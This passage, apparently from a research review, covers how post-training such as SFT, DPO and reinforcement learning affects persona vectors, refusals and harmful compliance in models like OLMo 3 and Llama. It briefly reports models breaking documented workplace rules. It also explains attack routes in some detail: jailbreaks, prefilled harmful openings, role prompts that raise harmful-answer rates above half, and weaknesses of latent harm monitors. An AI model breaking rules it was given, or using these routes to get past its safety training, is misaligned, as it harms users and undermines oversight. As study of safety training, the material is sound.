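Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The model in training gives the whole answer probability $p(y|x)$, and a frozen copy from before DPO gives it probability $p_0(y|x)$, so $r$ is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to such changes; for OLMo 3 it was 5. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The original form of DPO does not divide by length.

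In the question about the neighbour's lost wallet, for example, the chosen answer is to return it with the cash. This answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60 under the frozen copy. The rejected answer, to keep the cash, has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The two models are identical at the start, so $r$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$ = 0.69.

After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen to −56 and that of the rejected answer has fallen to −36. The chosen term, $\beta\,r(y_c)$, is (5/40) × 4 = 0.5 and the rejected term, $\beta\,r(y_r)$, is (5/20) × (−6) = −1.5. The difference is 2.0, $\sigma(2.0)$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The rejected answer is about 400 times less likely than before. The pair also influences further training less, because its gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

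The loss depends only on the difference between the terms. If the chosen answer had fallen to −64 and the rejected one to −40, the terms would be −0.5 and −2.5, and the loss would again be 0.13. Both answers would have become less likely, and the probability would have moved to answers outside the pair. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the chosen kind of answer.

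### The safety data in OLMo 3

OLMo 3's developers published their training data, so it is possible to count the safety examples in the Instruct line. They come from three public collections:

| Source | Prompts in SFT | Prompts in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| All safety prompts | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| All prompts | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
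| Safety share | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The earlier Think round of SFT included another 89,642 safety prompts out of 2,268,468 (4.0%). The reinforcement learning data had no safety category. Safety examples made up a larger share of the DPO data than of the SFT data, but SFT had about four times as many of them, or seven times as many counting both rounds. A shortage of safety examples therefore can't explain why SFT didn't weaken the evil vector.

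The preference pairs don't directly teach a model to prefer kindness to malice either. For many pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the large model's answer would be better. For others, they collected four answers from a pool of models, made sure two came from weak models, and had GPT-4.1 pick the best and worst. They wanted a large gap in quality because pairs of uniformly good answers had produced no gains over their older data.

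A rejected answer in the DPO data may be harmful, or just clumsy or wrong. The topic of the prompts also did not reliably predict what the model learnt. For example, coding scores fell when the developers added more coding prompts to the DPO mix. DPO might suppress evil through the 26,671 safety pairs, or through the other 233,000 pairs, whose chosen answers are consistently more competent and professional than the rejected ones. Repeating DPO without the safety pairs and steering the resulting model would show which, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked only with the released checkpoints.

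### Refusals follow a different pattern

*Olmo 3* also reports safety scores after each stage. Each score is an average over six tests, and higher is better. Most of the tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones. Two of the tests also penalise refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
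| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

In the Instruct models, refusal was already in place after SFT, and DPO hardly changed the average for the 7B model. But on a test of disguised requests, the share of harmful ones that the 7B model refused fell from 80.9% to 72.5% after DPO, while the share of harmless ones that it answered rose from 88.1% to 96.4%. DPO also made the model harder to steer towards evil, by Moskvoretskii and colleagues' measure. A single "safety" score would have hidden that the model became more resistant to a malicious persona while refusing fewer disguised harmful requests.

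The last stage can have a larger effect. The developers later extended Think 32B's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The new model refused 71.7% of disguised harmful requests, up from 25.6%, but it answered only 92.3% of harmless requests, down from 99.7%. The training prompts were mostly mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. *Olmo 3* does not explain the increase in safety, but some chat prompts came from an older SFT collection that contains safety examples, which may have contributed.

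### Training a model to consult a policy

OLMo 3's safety examples show the model a good answer without the rule behind it. OpenAI instead used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss, the open-weight family that includes the gpt-oss-20b from earlier sections. This method teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy and trains it to consult that policy before it answers.

The method has two stages. In the first, developers give a model requests along with the relevant parts of the policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A judge model with access to the policy selects the good examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The second stage is reinforcement learning. A reward model with access to the policy scores new answers,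 but it isn't shown the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to write acceptable reasoning that no longer reflects how it reached its answer.

If a user asks where to buy steroids, a model with this training might recall that the policy prohibits helping people obtain illegal drugs but allows medical information. It would then explain the health risks but decline to name a supplier. An advantage over imitation is that the model can apply a rule to requests unlike any in its training data.

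Deliberative alignment mainly targets harmful compliance. It may also affect character, since gpt-oss-20b refused even to write the malicious examples that Zeng and colleagues needed for an evil vector. But it doesn't guarantee that models will follow other people's rules. The gpt-oss models were among those that broke documented workplace rules in at least half of Lee and colleagues' runs. OpenAI released only the finished models, so outsiders cannot compare them before and after this training.

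### A model that DPO did not change

SFT followed by DPO is a common recipe, and in OLMo 3 DPO seems to have had an effect that SFT did not. The result was nearly the opposite in a small Brazilian model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. The first two attempts were on the previous generation of the model, and all three failed.

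The most informative attempt was the second, which trained the model to prefer good refusals over harmful answers it had written itself. By the end, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every training pair. Yet when it wrote freely, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four requests from its training data.

The training log helps explain how both can be true. It shows an average reward of 0.85 for chosen answers. With the original DPO loss and the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.1, this means that the log-probability of a refusal rose by 8.5, which makes the whole refusal about 5,000 times more likely. But if a refusal has 40 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 24% more likely. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 0.1%, that would rise to 0.12%, and the model would still begin by complying.

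Supervised training with refusals as the target worked. Menezes and colleagues used about 3,500 examples: 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests that might look sensitive, and 1,700 general ones. The model refused between 1% and 3% of harmful requests before this training and 97.2% of 218 new ones afterwards. A manual check of the other six responses found only one that clearly gave harmful help. The trained model also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests.

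The balance of the data mix mattered a lot. An earlier version contained only 10.6% general examples, and the model trained on it refused half of the legitimate requests in a small test.

This doesn't contradict the OLMo 3 result, because Menezes and colleagues measured refusals, not how easily they could steer the model towards malice. The two DPO runs also differed. OLMo 3 already refused most harmful requests when DPO began, whereas Manacá almost never did. OLMo 3's DPO took about 2,000 updates, while Manacá's second attempt took 153 at the same learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights. DPO may be good at strengthening behaviour that a model already shows but poor at introducing behaviour that it almost never shows. A larger DPO run on Manacá would test that explanation.

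### Identical training, different weaknesses

Two models trained with the same recipe can end up with different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models differ. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around safety training. The researchers took pretrained models with one billion parameters from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe. They put each model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often different models failed to refuse each prompt.

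| What two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 |

Repeating the post-training hardly changed which prompts succeeded, while repeating the pretraining changed them much more, even with the same data. Changing the data as well made little further difference. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after new pretraining. The pattern also held for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in SFT with examples from other public collections.

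Chance in pretraining largely determines where safety training fails, but the data recipe has a large influence on how often it fails. The recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training order for 19%, all with wide margins of error.

These results concern harmful compliance in small models, and no one has run the same experiment on persona vectors. They are still a reason for caution about the OLMo 3 comparison, which follows a single pretraining run, so part of DPO's apparent effect could be peculiar to that run.

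### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation of why pretraining should matter so much, which they call the persona selection model. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the characters that a pretrained model can already simulate. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. To predict an example's effect, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training moves the Assistant towards such characters, including in situations the examples never covered.

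Marks and colleagues state this informally. For a choice between only two characters, one kind and one malicious, it would amount to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{kind} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{kind})}{P(\text{malicious})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{kind})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}$$

Suppose the odds between a kind character and a malicious one start even, and the kind character is twice as likely to give each training answer. After ten such answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the kind character. The model can still write the malicious character but rarely does. A prompt that is 1,000 times more likely to appear with the malicious character than with the kind one would bring the odds back to about even, with no change to the parameters. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows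 how a persona could be very rare and still intact.

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite as evidence for this account, researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. In another case, Claude Opus 4, a closed model, had to complete a thought about its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a common goal for rogue AI in stories, and it is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded it.

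A rival account is that post-training teaches many separate habits, such as a polite tone and refusals on certain topics, without selecting an overall character. Both accounts can explain much of the checkpoint evidence.

Early persona vectors support the pretraining part of the persona selection model, because they show that something that produces malicious text exists before post-training and remains in the finished chat model. But a vector from a network trained on 13 billion tokens may represent hostile language more than a villain with beliefs and plans, and a habit account requires only the hostile language. Lu and colleagues found evidence more specific to the Assistant. The direction that separates it from other characters also exists in pretrained models, where it corresponds to helpful human types. Marks and colleagues warn of a bias in all such evidence, since features that survive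 from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them more often.

The drop in evil after DPO fits two explanations equally well. DPO could have made the Assistant a more firmly decent character, or added a mechanism that blocks malicious text regardless of the character.

Of the four traits, only impoliteness responded less to steering after SFT, as one would expect if the language model had learnt a tone of voice. This is harder for the persona selection model to explain, because hundreds of thousands of polite, helpful answers should be strong evidence of a kind character, and so should have weakened evil too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had also found that the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the two traits are related. A defender could reply that steering measures whether a persona remains available,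 not whether the language model would select it, and so does not test the prediction directly.

Manacá also looks more like a case of learning habits. When refusals dominated its safety data, it refused half of the legitimate requests, including some from people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. That fits a model that had learnt to refuse anything on a sensitive topic better than one portraying a considerate character. However, Manacá is small, and Marks and colleagues expect a weak model to portray its character badly.

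They make a similar allowance for the strange strings of symbols that can make a chat model comply with harmful requests, which they think exploit faults in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. Chang and colleagues' results fit that reading, since models that had learnt from the same text, and presumably the same personas, had different weaknesses. But if any behaviour out of character can count as a fault in the portrayal, the persona selection model becomes difficult to refute.

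## What training changes inside the network

DPO made OLMo 3 harder to steer towards evil, but this does not show what changed inside the network. Some researchers compare a model's parameters and activations before and after training. They mostly find that the parts that produce harmful text survive, and that many small changes elsewhere stop them from affecting the output. Almost all of this work studies offensive language or harmful compliance, so it is only indirect evidence about harmful character.

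### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers includes a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, which determines when it is active, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it is:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

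Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$, and $f$ is a function that is roughly zero for negative inputs.

Each value vector makes some words more likely. To find the ones that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Some of these promoted swear words and others insults. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, GPT-2 had a mean toxicity score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a single toxic vector while the model generated text lowered the score to 0.305.

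The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The parameters barely changed, and each one, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons became less active because small changes across the layers shifted the residual stream away from those neurons' keys.

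As a toy example, suppose a neuron's key is (1, −1) and the residual stream is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron is active and adds its toxic value vector. If training changes earlier layers so that the residual stream arrives as (1.4, 1.6), the dot product is −0.2 and the neuron is almost inactive, even though its key and value haven't changed.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they restored toxic output by reactivating the vectors. The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, since the same tiny parameter changes cut toxicity by more than half. The better evidence is that the old vectors still promoted toxic words whenever they were active.

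### A change spread across the network

If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, quieting only those neurons should have nearly the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models. They used activation patching, in which they ran the pretrained model but replaced the activations of selected neurons with the average activations those neurons had after DPO.

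| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of DPO's reduction from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all four neuron groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Most of the reduction came from slight shifts in a very large number of neurons. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raised the activations of those whose value vectors point away from it. Yang and colleagues split each set by whether a neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives the four groups in the table.

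These four groups together contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity, between 52% and 58% of all neurons, so they are not compact mechanisms. The remaining neurons changed in ways that increased toxicity, and DPO's overall effect is the difference between these reductions and increases. In two models, patching the four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left the other neurons unchanged.

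The newer study also finds that the toxic vectors survive, again with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but it gives a different explanation of what outweighs them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 256 most toxic neurons account for only about 3% of DPO's effect, which matters to anyone hoping to make a model safe by deleting a few bad neurons.

Both studies applied DPO directly to pretrained models and scored the outputs for offensive wording. Polite advice to keep a neighbour's lost cash would get a low toxicity score, so the results may not carry over to malice.

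### Safety training and the first few words

Researchers can also locate the effect of training by where in an answer it appears. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, gave both versions of a model the same request and the first part of its harmful answer, and measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed.

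The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position $k$ in the answer is

$$D_k = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{q(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $w$. After the request $x$ and the earlier answer tokens $y_{<k}$, the chat model gives $w$ probability $p$ and the pretrained model gives it probability $q$. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

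Suppose that only two first words are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the chat model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Then

$$D_1 = 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.1} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.9} \approx 1.99$$

Suppose a model is twenty tokens into a harmful answer and can either continue or break off. The pretrained model continues with probability 0.9 and the chat model with probability 0.85, so the divergence between them is now only 0.012. The chat model is slightly more likely to stop, but otherwise it behaves much like the pretrained one.

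The real models followed this pattern, with far higher divergence for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues called this "shallow safety alignment". The chat models also worded their refusals very similarly. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting the answer with a refusal is enough to make even a pretrained model look safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who apologise for not helping seldom go on to help, and pretrained models have already learnt this pattern. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the first few words of the answer.

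The chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied longer openings to a harmful answer. A few opening words can't teach a model the rest of the answer, so this is good evidence that harmful compliance was already latent in the models.

### Why the change concentrates at the start

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. The example answers that people write for SFT don't begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own attempts. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

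*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training updates the parameters. A language model tends to continue an answer the way it began, so the later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Training changes a model little where its predictions are already right.

In SFT, for example, the training signal for the correct token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If a pretrained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, the signal there is 0.999. If it gives the tenth word of the refusal a probability of 0.95, the signal there is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If, from some position onwards, the next token always has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then

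$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The left side measures how much a small change to the parameters $\theta$ can affect the model's prediction at a later position $t$, and $C$ is a constant. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, later positions contribute less to training. The argument covers both SFT and DPO.

However, the data do not fully support this assumption. Lyu and colleagues found that these probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens in the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for one exact word in open-ended text, but it still leaves half of the maximum training signal. The proof also applies only to the start of training, before the parameters have changed. The mechanism is probably real, but it is unlikely to explain all of the concentration without the one-sided examples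 that Qi and colleagues describe.

### Training that changes the whole answer

Qi and colleagues found that different training examples can produce deeper changes, which suggests that the examples are part of the cause. They trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This increased the divergence at later positions and often made the model more robust.

A newer method goes further with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with versions of DeepSeek-R1 ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. After a short round of SFT, they used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising in the reasoning that a request is harmful, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful. The KL divergence at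 each position, averaged over many examples, stayed high across the whole response on safety data and low on general data.

The models trained with ordinary methods show why the reasoning needs to be rewarded separately. The percentages below come from a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately. All three rows are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
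|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with one overall safety reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| *SAVeR²* | 98.9% | 77.9% |

Training with a single reward made almost every answer safe but hardly improved the reasoning. Rewarding both the answers and the reasoning improved both. Shallow alignment therefore results from particular training and is not inherent to language models.

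The KL results of the two studies are not directly comparable. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers, so a high value late in the answer would mean that the model was tending to break off. Sun and colleagues do not specify whether their responses were harmful or safe. If they were safe, a lasting difference could partly reflect a new style of reasoning. Sun and colleagues' models blocked 97.3% of jailbreak attempts on average in one test. However, the training also made the seven-billion-parameter model wrongly refuse 22.3% of harmless requests that look risky, up from 4.7%, even though it included harmless examples to prevent this.

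### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model might comply with a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference in the model's activations between these two cases.

Researchers compared the model's internal representations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and a point just after the fixed markers that chat software inserts before the model's reply. At both positions, requests that the model correctly refused formed one cluster and requests that it correctly answered formed another. The positions differed for harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted. At the end of the request, these lay closer to the other harmful requests, but after the markers they lay closer to the harmless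 requests that the model had accepted. The earlier position seemed to represent harm, and the later one the decision to refuse.

Each position also gives a direction, computed the same way as a persona vector. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Steering the model along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represent different things.

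Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, it replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is hard to interpret, because a model might also use "No" to refuse. A request to make a bomb gives a clearer test. The model normally replied "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction should have reinforced that reply if the direction represented a judgement of harm, but it changed the reply to "No". The refusal direction appears to make words of refusal more likely, even when they mean that the request is harmless.

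When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but their internal representation of harm hardly changed. Their activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replicated the separation in five model families, but found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions overlap in the middle layers and separate mainly in the later ones. It also examined activations while a model was writing its answer. Some jailbreaks had prevented the prompt from registering as harmful, yet a harm signal appeared after the model had begun the harmful answer, too late to stop it.

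Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of more than four in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. This suggests that the gap between detecting harm and refusing had helped jailbreaks succeed, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the two directions may not explain the whole drop.

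### How much a harm signal contains

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so it is easy to mistake a signal of refusal for a signal of harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) addressed this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by comparing 15 open-weight chat models on prompts where the models disagreed.

Take the prompts that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's harm signal is stronger for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The test statistic is

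$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both models have the same harm signal, $\Pi$ is zero. For instance, if $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.7, then $\pi_{BA}$ must be 0.3, because B answered every prompt that A refused. If each signal follows its own model's refusals, $\Pi$ is positive. For comparison, a direct reading of each model's probability of opening with a refusal gave values of 0.45 and 0.49 on two sets of prompts.

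The results support Zhao and colleagues' basic claim. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of whether each model refused, while the signal just before the reply varied with refusal.

The harm signal worked less well as a detector. Zhao and colleagues had used it to build Latent Guard, a monitor meant to catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. On reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked requests by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard did in every model. More sophisticated methods of reading the same activations did about as well as ordinary text classifiers, so Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the activations contain information about harm beyond what can be inferred from the wording.

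The later signal did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But this signal mostly reflects the decision to refuse, and the models had already refused some of the extra prompts it caught, in unusual wording that the automatic count missed.

An exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, gives a more extreme example of the influence of wording. They computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Even at the earliest checkpoints, when the network was still close to random, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in more than 90% of pairs. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can separate the two sets when the network has learnt almost nothing. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test requests, the figure for those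 checkpoints fell to 60–80%.

### Safety hidden by reasoning training

Further training can also hide safe behaviour. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied two models that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning, a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a Qwen model with seven billion. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama model gave harmful answers 33% of the time and the Qwen model 45%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt cut these rates to 17% and 23%, but also lowered each model's score on a mathematics test by 11 points.

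The trade-off suggested that reasoning and refusal compete inside the network. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the parts that mattered most for reasoning problems, sparing those that also mattered for safety examples. Both models became clearly safer. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference, so general damage alone does not explain the improvement. They concluded that reasoning training had masked the models' safety mechanisms without removing them. They then fine-tuned unpruned models to imitate the pruned models' activations on harmful requests. This restored much of the safe behaviour while preserving the ability to reason, and a similar approach worked on a medical model.

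The comparison with random pruning is not quite fair. The targeted method protected the parts that matter for safety examples, but random pruning did not. Those examples also came from one of the two benchmarks used to test the result. A better control would protect the same parts and remove an equal number of others unrelated to reasoning.

The origin of the hidden safety is also unclear. Li and colleagues note that the DeepSeek models in this series did not start from safety-trained models, so reasoning training can't have masked the results of earlier safety training. The experiments with refusal openings suggest that some of the ability to refuse may come from pretraining. *SafeEvo* (2026) also supports this, reporting that the pretrained Llama-3-8B already has a refusal circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce refusals. After several steps of safety training,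 the circuit had a similarity of about 0.60 to the original, so the training had considerably altered an existing mechanism.

The refusal mechanism seems to be more stable once a model has learnt to refuse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took a refusal direction from a checkpoint after SFT and used it to steer versions that had been trained further. In four model families, the direction still worked after every training method except one that itself steered the model towards refusal during training.

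The reasoning models reverse the usual case, because the interventions bring back refusals instead of harmful answers. The prompting result is the weaker evidence because the prompt included examples of the safe behaviour the researchers hoped to see. Imitating those examples shows that a model can refuse, but not that reasoning training had suppressed a tendency to refuse. The pruning result comes closer to showing this, since pruning added no examples or instructions.

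### Capacity and tendency

Even a well-behaved model would probably contain the machinery for harmful text, because it would need to represent insults to moderate a forum and cruelty to summarise a novel about a tyrant. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 therefore show that the capacity to write toxic text survives, but neither they nor the steering results for OLMo 3 show how often a model would use that capacity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care about what follows from the mere presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks.

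Evidence about what a model tends to do has to come from the parts of the network that are active during use. Lee and colleagues measured how active the toxic neurons were before and after DPO, but they used prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. Repeating the measurement on ordinary conversations would give better evidence about typical use.

It would also help to know how close the machinery is to becoming active. In the toy neuron, training reduced the product of the key and the residual stream from 1 to −0.2, so a slight shift in the residual stream would make the neuron active again. If training had reduced the product to −20, reactivating the neuron would take a far larger shift. The key and value vectors would be intact in both cases, so comparing them before and after training would not distinguish the two.

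## Prompts and long conversations that bring out other personas

Text alone can move an unaltered chat model away from its Assistant persona. A prompt that assigns the model a suitable role can raise its rate of harmful answers from a few per cent to well over half. Some conversations unintentionally have a milder effect. Most of the measured harm is compliance with harmful requests. Chat models often perform badly when researchers ask them to play a convincing villain.

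### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how far a chat model is from its default character, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the user's first message) for each. They combined these prompts with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role and separated those that fully played it from those in which the model still called itself an AI.

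For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction had theatrical or fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along this direction were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

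The default Assistant was close to one extreme of this direction, only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered. On the other leading directions, it was between 27% and 50% of the way in. The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis at each layer:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the model's average activation when it answers the same questions without playing a role, and $a_r$ is the vector for one of the $R$ roles that it played fully. The vector $v$ is built like a persona vector, with the Assistant in place of a trait. Projecting an activation onto $v$ shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

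Steering the models away from the Assistant along this axis made them take on a new identity more often. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally said that it was a language model, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Two findings suggest that pretraining had already created much of this structure. First, the pretrained version of Gemma had nearly the same principal directions when it processed the chat model's answers. This is weak evidence, because the answers differed in wording, and Maruyama and Pace's OLMo results show that wording alone can separate activations even in an almost random network. Second, Lu and colleagues used axes from chat models to steer the pretrained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed first-person descriptions. Steering towards the Assistant produced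 more therapists, consultants and friendly people, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. This is better evidence, because the pretrained models were writing new text.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to identify a set of features that move a model between the Assistant and role-play. Nearly all of these features are almost inactive when the model answers as the Assistant. Other personas therefore seem to depend partly on features that the model has but barely uses in normal operation.

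### Role prompts and harmful answers

To test whether roles weaken safety training, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of a role prompt and a harmful question from an existing jailbreak collection, covering 44 categories of harm. When the models received only the questions, they gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, depending on the model. With the role prompts, the rate was 65.3% to 88.5%. The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers, so judging errors can't explain a difference this large.

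A few sentences of role description could not have taught the models what they then wrote, so the experiment is strong evidence that harmful compliance was latent. It is much weaker evidence of latent malice, because every question already asked for something harmful. The collection's roles were also designed to make compliance likely. In one case, the prompt described an extremist who favours violence to protect the environment, and the question asked for ways to disrupt businesses, so the user had requested an extremist's answer. A test of harmful character would assign the role and then ask about something innocent, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

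A second experiment put the role and the harmful question in separate turns. The model first took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often its next answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

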